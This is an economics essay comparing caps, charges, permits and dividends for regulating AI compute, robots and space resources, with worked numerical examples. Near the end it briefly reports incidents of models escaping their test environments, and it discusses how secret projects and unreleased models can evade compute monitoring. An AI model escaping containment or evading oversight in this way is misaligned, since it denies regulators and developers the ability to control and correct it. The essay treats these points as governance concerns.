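How permits are allocated also changes how Christoph's risk multipliers affect companies' finances. Suppose two developers each have a marginal value of 100 − 4q and share 30 permits. Without multipliers, each uses 15 units. If evaluators decide that the second developer is twice as risky and must give up two permits per unit, the permit price settles at 36, the safer developer uses 16 units and the riskier one uses 7. In an auction, the riskier developer pays 504 for its 7 units, or 72 per unit, and the safer one pays 36 per unit. But if the regulator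 gives each developer 15 free permits, the riskier one needs only 14 and sells the other for 36. It still uses only 7 units, but it makes money from the scheme instead of paying for the danger it continues to create.

### When an equal ration does better

Auctions favour whoever can pay most, and ability to pay is a poor guide to need when some bidders are much richer than others. Weitzman's *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity...* (1977) compares a market with an equal ration for everyone. It considers only goods whose fair distribution society treats as an end in itself. Its examples are legal aid, medical assistance and education, all of which AI systems already provide to some extent.

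In his model, a person facing a price p buys

A − B·m·p + z

units. A and B are constants. The number z measures how much more or less than average this person needs the good, and m measures how much an extra dollar matters to them, so m is high for the poor and low for the rich. Across the population, z averages zero and m averages one. The ideal is to give each person the average amount plus z, which is what people would buy if they all had the same income. Weitzman measures each system by the average squared distance from that ideal. An equal ration ignores differences in need, and a market lets differences in income distort the result, so if need and income are unrelated,

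advantage of the market = Var(z) − B²p²·Var(m),

where Var is the variance.

Suppose there are 10 units of some AI service per person, A is 20, B is 1 and the market price is 10. Each person's need is either 3 above or 3 below the average. In the unequal society m is 0.5 for the rich and 1.5 for the poor, and in the more equal one it is 0.8 and 1.2.

| Person | Ideal | Equal ration | Market, unequal society | Market, more equal society |
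|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, greater need | 13 | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Rich, lesser need | 7 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Poor, greater need | 13 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Poor, lesser need | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Average squared miss | 0 | 9 | 25 | 4 |

The market is better than the ration in the more equal society but worse in the unequal one, where under the market the rich person with little need gets more than the poor person with great need. Tighter supply improves the ration relative to the market, because a higher price makes income matter more. If supply fell to 6 units per person in the more equal society, the price would rise to 14 and the market's advantage would shrink from 5 to about 1.

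Letting people sell their rations changes the answer. Weitzman accepts the usual argument that a legal market in ration tickets makes both buyers and sellers better off, but points out that the good may still not reach those who need it most. In the unequal society, the poor person with the greater need would sell 2 of their 10 units and end up with 20 in cash and 8 units, which is 5 short of the ideal. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the aim was to provide the service or to help the poor.

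The model leaves out the revenue from selling at the market price, which Weitzman warns "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". In the example, this revenue is 100 per person. A government that auctioned the service and divided the proceeds equally among everyone would narrow the income gap that made the ration attractive.

The argument for rationing is weak for permits that companies buy, because society has no particular interest in each company getting a fair share of chips. It is stronger for guaranteeing each household a minimum of AI medical advice or teaching, especially if a cap has made computing expensive. A non-transferable allowance for households could be combined with an auction for companies.

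### Taxing tokens and computing for revenue

Some proposals to tax AI aim mainly to raise revenue. *Position* starts from the worry that automation will erode the taxes governments now collect from workers, and recommends a surcharge when someone buys the use of an AI model. The paper claims this would be better than the older idea of taxing robots because governments could enforce it with the systems they are developing to monitor computing, and because the country where people use the model would collect the money, even if the model runs on chips abroad.

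Collecting the tax at the point of sale partly answers the objection that a tax drives data centres overseas, since moving them doesn't change where the customers are. Mowshowitz and Calero both noticed that a tax collected this way still misses companies that run their own models. A tax on chips or electricity would cover those companies' computing, but only inside the country.

A fixed tax per token is a charge, while a tax set as a percentage of the price is a share of sales. As prices fall, the fixed tax becomes a larger percentage of the price. If prices fell by 70 per cent a year, as Zhang and colleagues estimated, a fixed tax that started at 10 per cent of the price would reach 33 per cent after one year and 111 per cent after two. A legislature that set such a tax to raise revenue would end up restraining use heavily without having decided to. A percentage tax avoids that, but brings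 in less per token as the price falls.

Neither kind will easily replace the taxes that workers pay. Suppose a worker earned $60,000 and paid $15,000 in tax, and a company now gets the same work done with $3,000 of tokens. A 10 per cent token tax collects $300. Collecting $15,000 would require a rate of 500 per cent. Most of the value is in the $57,000 the company has saved, which reaches its owners as profit or its customers as lower prices. Taxes on profits or consumer spending would apply to much more of that value.

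The standard economic objection to taxing computing is similar. Companies use computing to make other things, so taxing it makes them produce in a more expensive way, while a tax on profits or final sales can raise money with less waste. In the original example, if use harmed no one, the charge of 40 would raise 1,200 but destroy 400 of value, because users would give up 20 units that were worth something to them. A share of profit would raise 1,000 and destroy nothing. With harm of 10 + q, the same charge adds 600 to net benefit and still raises 1,200. The case for a compute tax is therefore weak if its only purpose is to raise money, and anyone who defends it as a way to prevent harm has to show that the harm exists and rises with computing.

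Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* combines both approaches in a modest scheme. It proposes charging large AI data centres a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity, starting now. It also builds on the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI companies promise in advance to share their profits if AI makes them extraordinarily rich. Valenti, who is not an economist, is unsure of the numbers. If all data centres used 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly the International Energy Agency's projection for 2030, a $3 fee would raise $3 billion, or less than 40 cents for each person in the world. The fee could establish a system for collecting and paying out money, but any large dividend would have to come from AI companies' profits.

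### Robot permits and a citizens' dividend

Larsen and colleagues propose tradable robot and compute permits in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and put it off until 2040. They recommend this "Plan A", but the team gives something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

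In the scenario, countries agree to let their total production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year, but Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year. The figures may measure different things, because the fourfold limit applies to machines, while Rodriguez and Cox discuss the growth of national economies, which reaches about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33.

*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes an American cap of 80 million robots and computing capacity equal to 5 billion H100 chips by 2032. Under this cap, companies want so many more robots that a permit for one costs about $200,000. Citizens receive the auction proceeds as a dividend. Selling all 80 million robot permits in one year at that price would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people. The yearly sum would be smaller if each permit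 lasted several years, and larger if it included the compute permits.

Accounts of the dividend's size differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, puts it at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in most prices. The podcast Buying Into the Singularity interviewed two of the scenario's authors, and the episode's description mentions $1 million a year, growing to $10 million by 2040. These sums are hard to compare when prices are changing so fast. All of them depend on the economy growing far faster than any in history.

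A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. If output rose 200-fold and the population stayed steady, average income would rise by as much even if one person received all of the gain. The dividend determines how many people share the gain. Most people would have little other income by 2036–37, when Rodriguez and Cox say only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs.

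That dependence can create pressure to loosen the cap. In the original example, an auction of q permits raises q(100 − 2q), which is highest at 25 units, so a government that wanted only money would choose a cap slightly tighter than the best one. But if there turn out to be ten times as many uses, 30 permits would raise 2,820 and 250 permits would raise 12,500. Citizens who live on the dividend would together gain 9,680 from the looser cap and suffer 33,000 of extra harm. They would reject the looser cap if they could foresee that harm, but many might vote for it if the harm were a small added chance of catastrophe.

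Astral Codex Ten says that the plan ties the dividend to the amount of compute. This protects people's purchasing power when most goods are becoming cheaper and compute is what everyone wants, but it gives every citizen a direct interest in more compute. Paying the permit revenue into a fund that gives people a steady income would weaken that interest. The fund could also hold stock, as Sanders's bill proposes.

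People may also fear that governments will stop paying citizens whose work the government no longer needs. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* calls this fear perhaps too fatalistic. Every developed country already supports large groups whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, and taxpayers keep funding this support because each would be punished for cheating. Epoch AI still sees why people might want a stronger guarantee. One option is for people to own shares in the machines personally, since a government that wanted to stop the income would have to seize property instead of passing a smaller budget. But people can sell their shares, and some would soon have none.

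Countries also have to divide the permits among themselves. Dividing them by population would give China about four times as many as the United States. Dividing them by the number of existing robots would reward whoever built the most before the talks, just as free permits based on past use do. Trading would move permits to wherever robots are most valuable, but countries would care where the robots ended up as well as who got paid, since a large robot workforce could also be a military threat. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

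Under the plan, ordinary consumers wouldn't need permits at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that this could change if consumer hardware production seemed likely to roughly double, because someone might then collect enough hardware to train a dangerous model. Governments could then cap consumer chips, have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI, or cap only those that can still train AI. The last option would give manufacturers a reason to make the safer chips, since they could sell unlimited numbers of them without buying permits.

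### Dividing what nobody owns

The seller in a permit auction on Earth has some right to the proceeds, but no one has that right in space because no state owns the orbits. Rao and colleagues calculated a yearly fee of $235,000 per satellite for 2040, which would raise $23.5 billion a year for every 100,000 satellites. Each state would probably want to tax its own operators.

The law on asteroid material is no clearer. Under the Outer Space Treaty, countries should explore and use space in the interests of all, but The Space Review reports no universal agreement on what this requires. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own laws on space mining, while a United Nations committee is still discussing whether an international framework is needed.

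The philosopher Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, compares two models for sharing such material. One, suggested by James Schwartz, would give mining rights to states, much as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates states' use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Ternier leans towards the other, which follows the rules for mining the deep seabed, where an international authority controls access on behalf of humanity.

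One of the seabed rules requires a share in kind. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine certain minerals must propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The authority then chooses one half to reserve for itself or for developing countries. Since the company doesn't know which half it will keep, it has reason to divide the area fairly, even though it knows more about the site than the authority does. The same method could work for an asteroid or a belt of them, without anyone having to put a price on the material.

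It would not restrain the miners, though, and requiring them to hand over a share of what they have already extracted could make them take more. In the example where each unit costs 20 to acquire, a user with no rule takes 40 units. If it has to hand over 40 per cent of the units it takes, it takes 55.6, keeps 33.3 and gives away 22.2. Each unit it keeps is more expensive, so it keeps fewer, but it also has to extract the share it gives away. If the mining itself causes the harm, as with debris, the share increases that harm. The seabed rule avoids this by dividing the site before anyone digs.

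Plan A's epilogue goes further and divides the rest of the universe. Astral Codex Ten mentions auctions to decide who gets how many galaxies. Readers debating *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum describe tickets that would give each person about a ten-billionth of everything humanity could reach. One reader doubts that people with little interest in space would sell their tickets, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small fraction of them. The same reader worries about giving large regions to religious fanatics. Another replies that agreements to live and let live have worked better than wars over religion, and adds that the plan would ban slavery and torture everywhere.

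*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the plan would turn the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent property rights over cosmic resources. On Earth a poor family can hope to earn its way up, but it could no longer do so once AI does all the work. Equal tickets would help only while people kept them. If buyers could pay with shares in AI companies, the poorest people might sell first, like the poor person in Weitzman's example who sold part of a ration. Banning ticket sales, or letting people lease their tickets only for a limited time, would protect later generations but prevent some useful trades.

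A small share of space's resources would make everyone rich. By Forethought's estimate of the energy in the solar system, 1 per cent of it would be ten million times the sunlight that falls on Earth. A company or country that gave away that 1 per cent would still have 99 times as much as everyone else combined. This split could satisfy someone who worries mainly about poverty, but anyone who fears that an early lead would become permanent would still want a cap.

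## Revising the rule as technology changes

The choice between a cap and a charge matters less when the regulator can revise the rule often, as Weitzman suggests in his remark about continual adjustment. Suppose that marginal value in the original example rises steadily by 10 a year, and that the regulator sets the rule exactly right at each revision. If it revises every five years, the average yearly loss is 139 under a cap and 35 under a charge. If it revises every year, the losses are 5.6 and 1.4. The loss is still four times as large under a cap, but the difference falls from 104 to about 4.

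Revising a rule helps less when the harm it allowed outlasts it. For example, carbon dioxide emitted under a bad rule stays in the air after the regulator corrects the rule.

### Harm that accumulates

Newell and Pizer (2000), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's comparison to harm that depends on an accumulated stock. Each year the stock S loses a fraction δ and gains that year's use:

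Sₜ = (1 − δ)Sₜ₋₁ + qₜ

In the notation for resource use, let h be the rate at which one year's marginal harm rises as the stock grows. Their result becomes

Δ = σ²(v − hLM)/(2v²)

L = (1 + r)/[(1 + r) − (1 − δ)²(1 + g)]

In this formula, r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of h. L counts the later years in which a unit still does harm. M is 1 if the errors in value are unrelated from year to year, and larger if they persist. When each unit disappears within the year, L and M are both 1 and the formula reduces to Weitzman's.

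For carbon dioxide, Newell and Pizer used a decay rate of 0.83 per cent, a discount rate of 5 per cent and growth in h of 2.5 per cent, which makes L about 25. A charge is still worth much more than a cap, by $520 million in a single year and $35 billion over forty years, in 1998 dollars. A one-year cap would do as well as a one-year charge only if the harm line were 7,300 times as steep as they estimated. For a forty-year cap, the line would have to be 360 times as steep.

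The harm line is so flat because one year's emissions add little to the stock of carbon in the atmosphere. In the paper's data, human activity had added about 170 billion tons to that stock, and yearly emissions were 5 billion tons. A 10 per cent error in a year's emissions changes the human-added stock by about 0.3 per cent, so the last ton emitted that year does almost the same harm as the first.

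This reasoning applies poorly to AI chips. Newell and Pizer find that a charge is generally better if the best policy cuts use by less than about 40 per cent, except when the stock is less than twenty times the yearly flow. The Bank of Canada estimates that US computing capacity is more than tripling each year. If a stock triples in a year, that year's additions are twice the stock at the start, so a single year's purchases can change marginal harm substantially.

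Other AI resources last for different lengths of time. The table assumes a 5 per cent discount rate and a constant harm slope. The decay rates are illustrative.

| Resource | Share of the stock lost each year | L |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | All of it | 1 |
| Chips | 25% | 2.2 |
| Debris in a high orbit | 3% | 9.6 |
| Published model, or permanent claim to land or space | None | 21 |

Once a company publishes a trained model for anyone to download, the copies don't wear out, though they may become less dangerous as defences improve. A permanent claim on an asteroid doesn't wear out either. With v = 2, a cap on such claims is better than a charge once each further unit adds about 0.1 to the yearly marginal harm, while the threshold for electricity is 2.

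### Errors that last

Lasting errors also weaken the case for a charge. Suppose harm depends on total use over two successive years and all occurs at the end, with marginal harm rising by 1 per unit. Marginal value falls by 2 per unit and is 10 higher or lower than expected. A charge already applies in the second year, so use that year is 5 units above or below its target. The regulator must choose a rule for the first year.

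A charge in the first year adds 25 more to average value than a cap, because it lets users respond. If the two years' errors are unrelated, the charge also adds 12.5 to average harm, so it is better by 12.5. If the same error lasts through both years, total use is off by 10 units instead of 5, which adds 37.5 to average harm and makes the charge worse by 12.5.

Karp and the economist Christian Traeger have used a related argument against the usual preference for carbon taxes. An invention that makes emissions cheaper to cut today will also reduce emissions in later years, so a tonne emitted now joins a smaller future stock and does less harm. Its value and its harm therefore fall together. In AI, a better algorithm may make a chip more valuable and lead companies to buy more chips in later years. Today's chip then joins a larger stock and does more harm, so its value and harm rise together.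 In both cases the errors have a positive covariance, which favours a cap.

A cap can also benefit from expected changes in policy. Pizer and Brian Prest studied permits that companies can save for later years or borrow from them. The price of such a permit depends partly on the cap that companies expect next year. If they trust the regulator to respond sensibly to news, the price starts to move before the regulator acts, while a charge stays the same until the regulator changes it. But if later caps follow political pressure, companies' guesses about politics distort today's price, and a charge may be better. An AI regulator would start with no record to help companies decide whether to trust it.

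### How better algorithms wear out both rules

Companies keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. *Effective compute* adjusts the number of operations for these improvements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability. It measures how capability rises with training compute within families of models that share a training method, then estimates how much of the progress at the frontier is not explained by extra compute. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year.

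If the effective compute from each operation grows sixfold a year, a fixed limit on operations allows 36 times as much effective compute after two years, and a fixed charge per operation falls to 1/36 of its original level per unit of effective compute. Ho and colleagues' figures also imply that much of the progress would continue if training compute were frozen. Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, and about 0.3 of that would have come from algorithms alone.

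In the original example, let q count effective units. After one year, a cap of 30 allows 180 effective units, more than the 50 that users would take if use were free. The charge of 40 falls to 6.7 per effective unit, so users take 46.7. The loss rises from zero to 600 under the cap and 417 under the charge. If there are also ten times as many uses by then, the best amount is 75, but the cap allows 180 and the charge lets use reach 467. The charge therefore causes a smaller loss than the cap if demand stays the same, but a larger one if demand grows this much.

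The sixfold estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three families of models. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that efficiency in an image-recognition task doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

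| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | What a limit of 10²⁴ operations allows after two years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, small language models | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

Scale may explain part of the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A low limit may therefore lose its effect more slowly than a high one. It may also slow the search for better algorithms, since companies can test some ideas only in very large runs.

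If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, after about seven months a training run within the 10²⁴-operation limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty could match DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100 chips could do in about 20 days, two years from now, what would take it two years today.

Evidence from the AI company Anthropic makes the problem look more urgent. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve showing that the company's models have kept improving at predicting text. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap of 10²⁷, the figure Calero used as an example, would not have restricted any of those models.

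The day after Kaplan's article appeared, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, for instance, makes new algorithms public because it assumes inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the danger depends on how much compute the worst abilities need. Another reader concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so its pause can't last as long. That seems right even on Nesov's figures, because the compute needed for any given ability falls as algorithms improve.

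None of this weakens a rule aimed at a physical effect, such as strain on a power grid. That strain depends on how many megawatts a data centre draws, however efficiently it uses them.

### Limits that move

A regulator could write the expected improvement into the rule. To hold effective compute steady against a sixfold annual gain, it would cut the limit on operations by five sixths each year, or raise the charge from 40 to 240 and then to 1,440. Errors in the assumed rate compound. Ho and colleagues' central estimates for their three model families were four-, five- and twentyfold. After three years, the limit would be 3.4 times too tight if the true rate is fourfold, or 37 times too loose if it is twentyfold.

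Calero prefers a limit that rises at a set rate to one that never moves, because a rising limit lets capability grow slowly while people prepare. The regulator can change the rate as evidence arrives. But if the limit applies to operations, effective compute can grow faster than the limit because algorithms also improve. If operations grow fourfold a year, the rate of Plan A's permits, and algorithms improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. To let effective compute grow only fourfold, the limit on operations would have to fall by a third each year.

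Any schedule set in advance can also become outdated. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A schedule drawn up in 2023 would not have reflected this acceleration.

Another approach is to limit the share of compute that AI companies use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15 per cent and would have companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. They want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

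Capping research at a proportion of a company's compute doesn't require forecasting how algorithms will improve, but the amount allowed grows with the company. In one example, research on capabilities takes 64 per cent of a company's compute, and reducing that share to 15 per cent cuts it by about three quarters. If the company's total compute tripled each year, the research would be using as much compute as before the cut after 16 months.

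The cut also slows research by less than its size suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With labour unchanged, going from 64 to 15 per cent cuts the speed to about 52 per cent of what it was. If AI systems then did enough of the work to multiply research labour by 3.3, the speed would fully recover. Tadepalli still concludes that limits on research compute are promising, because growth in that compute explains more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than people had thought.

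A regulator could also limit capability directly. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher who thinks this is much better than measuring compute, because loss reflects gains in efficiency.

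Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Tillman (2026) explains in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models also get better when they use more compute per task after training, even more than they used per task during training. A company could stay within a limit on loss or on training operations and still make its models much more capable in either of these ways.

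### Capability that builds up behind a cap

While a cap limits training runs, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Calero calls the gap between what companies are allowed to do and what they could do an *overhang*. When the cap ends, companies can close this gap quickly. After two years of sixfold annual improvements, a company could jump to 36 times the old effective compute without buying any more chips.

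A short pause can therefore do harm. Calero asks how much time people will have in the *critical window*, the period when AI is close enough to a dangerous ability for safety work to be most useful but hasn't reached it. A slowdown has to last through the window to help. A six-month pause well before the window adds no time to it, and if the rebound is still under way when the window opens, society passes through it faster than it would have without the pause.

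The overhang also makes the cap harder to enforce. As the forbidden ability becomes cheaper, more companies and countries can afford it, and each has more to gain by breaking the rule. Gan's model of an agreement between two countries includes a similar time pressure. Calero mentions that a cap lasting several years could offset this by reducing demand for chips, which would slow hardware improvement, but he doesn't claim to know how large this effect is.

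A charge relieves some of this pressure by itself. Under a cap, the regulator can relieve it gradually by raising the limit in steps. If those steps doubled effective compute every three months, a 36-fold overhang would take about 15 months to clear.

Capability can also build up inside companies that face no cap. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A tax or limit on sales to customers would not restrain models like these, and the regulator might not know they exist.

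Calero accepts that a full pause is right if harm jumps sharply with capability, if the jump comes without warning, if safety work gets no more useful as the danger approaches, or if preparation takes so long that only a pause can provide the time. The first two conditions are close to the fears behind the treaty. Its supporters would then have to explain how to end the pause, or how to stop research on chips and algorithms as well.

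### Mistakes that revision cannot undo

The chance to revise a rule is worth most when the first decision leaves options open. Suppose a claim to asteroid material is worth 10 a year to a miner. There is a 20 per cent chance that the mining will do 60 of harm to others every year, and the regulator will find out after one year. A permanent claim has an expected net benefit of 10 − 12 = −2 a year, so the regulator should refuse it. A one-year lease also loses 2 on average in its first year, but the regulator renews it only if the mining proves harmless. From then on the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 = 8 a year.

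This example leaves out a drawback of the lease, which is that a miner who may lose the site after a year will invest less in it. A longer lease or compensation for equipment would reduce that problem. The case for leases looks strong for space claims, where the material will still be there in a century.

Some decisions can't be made temporary with something like a lease. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and fining an operator doesn't remove its debris from a high orbit. In the earlier tests with large errors, a cap set just above a threshold did much worse than one set just below it. If the damage is permanent, the regulator can't undo that mistake by lowering the cap later. This is consistent with Newell and Pizer's conclusion that a charge can be the better rule while a threshold is far off, but that an imminent threshold calls for an immediate limit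 on quantity.

Excessive caution can also cause permanent losses. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty of timing an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is meant to avoid this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose evidence that later laws can use.

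### What to measure, and when to act

A cap and a charge each produce some of the evidence the regulator needs. If 30 permits trade at 50 when the regulator expected 40, marginal value is 10 higher than it thought, and the best cap is 33.3. If users facing a charge of 40 take 35 units instead of 30, the regulator learns the same thing. But Newell and Pizer warn that adjusting a rule gives companies a reason to behave strategically. A company might bid up permit prices this year to get a looser cap next year.

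A regulator can't judge how dangerous a model is from permit prices or the amount of use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Tracking the division of compute requires a definition of capabilities research that companies can't easily evade. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit.

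Outside evaluators already have trouble getting and publishing such evidence. The evaluation group METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tests are also falling behind the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A regulator would need a legal right to inspect unreleased models and money to keep replacing its tests.

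How often to revise the rule depends on what each revision costs. In the example where marginal value rises by 10 a year, if each revision costs 100 in analysis and disruption, the best interval between revisions is about 2.1 years for the cap and 3.3 years for the charge. The charge needs revising less often because users make part of the adjustment themselves.

Limits on training compute need to change much faster. The California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires yearly recommendations, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definition of a "frontier model". If the pace is sixfold a year, a limit that the state revised only once a year could become six times too loose between revisions. An automatic cut of 36 per cent each quarter would keep that factor below 1.6, and the yearly review could then focus on whether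 the sixfold estimate was still right.

The rule needs a separate trigger for sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. If one review in ten coincided with a real acceleration and the method always caught it, 100 reviews would produce about 44 alarms, of which only 10 would be real. An alarm therefore justifies a temporary freeze and an investigation, but not a permanent cut.

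Calero suggests automatic circuit breakers because governments decide slowly. He would also consider a path fixed in advance, along which the rule tightens or loosens unless officials override it. For emergencies, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown and cap AI's use in designing its own successors. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

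For computing, these pieces could fit together as follows. The intervals and triggers are starting points that a regulator would have to test.

| Measure | Interval | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to reach a fixed capability | Every quarter | Any measured change | Adjust the limit or charge by formula |
| Capability of the best models, including unreleased ones | Every quarter | Growth at twice the expected rate | Freeze the limit and investigate for three months |
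| Share of compute and research labour going into stronger AI | Every quarter, with an audit | A share set in advance | Tighten the cap on research compute |
| Serious incidents | Immediately | Loss of control over a system | Shut the system down |
| Permit prices, or use under a charge | Every quarter | A persistent gap from the forecast | Re-estimate marginal value |
| Slopes of marginal value and marginal harm | Every year | v falls below hLM, or rises above it | Reconsider the choice of instrument |

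When a threshold may be near, loosening the limit should be harder than tightening it. If the limit is tightened by mistake for three months, companies lose some valuable use that most of them can resume afterwards, but if it is loosened by mistake, a company may train and release a model that nobody can withdraw. It makes sense to let a formula tighten the limit automatically but to let only named officials loosen it, with published evidence. For everyday uses of AI with little risk of permanent harm, a formula can do both.
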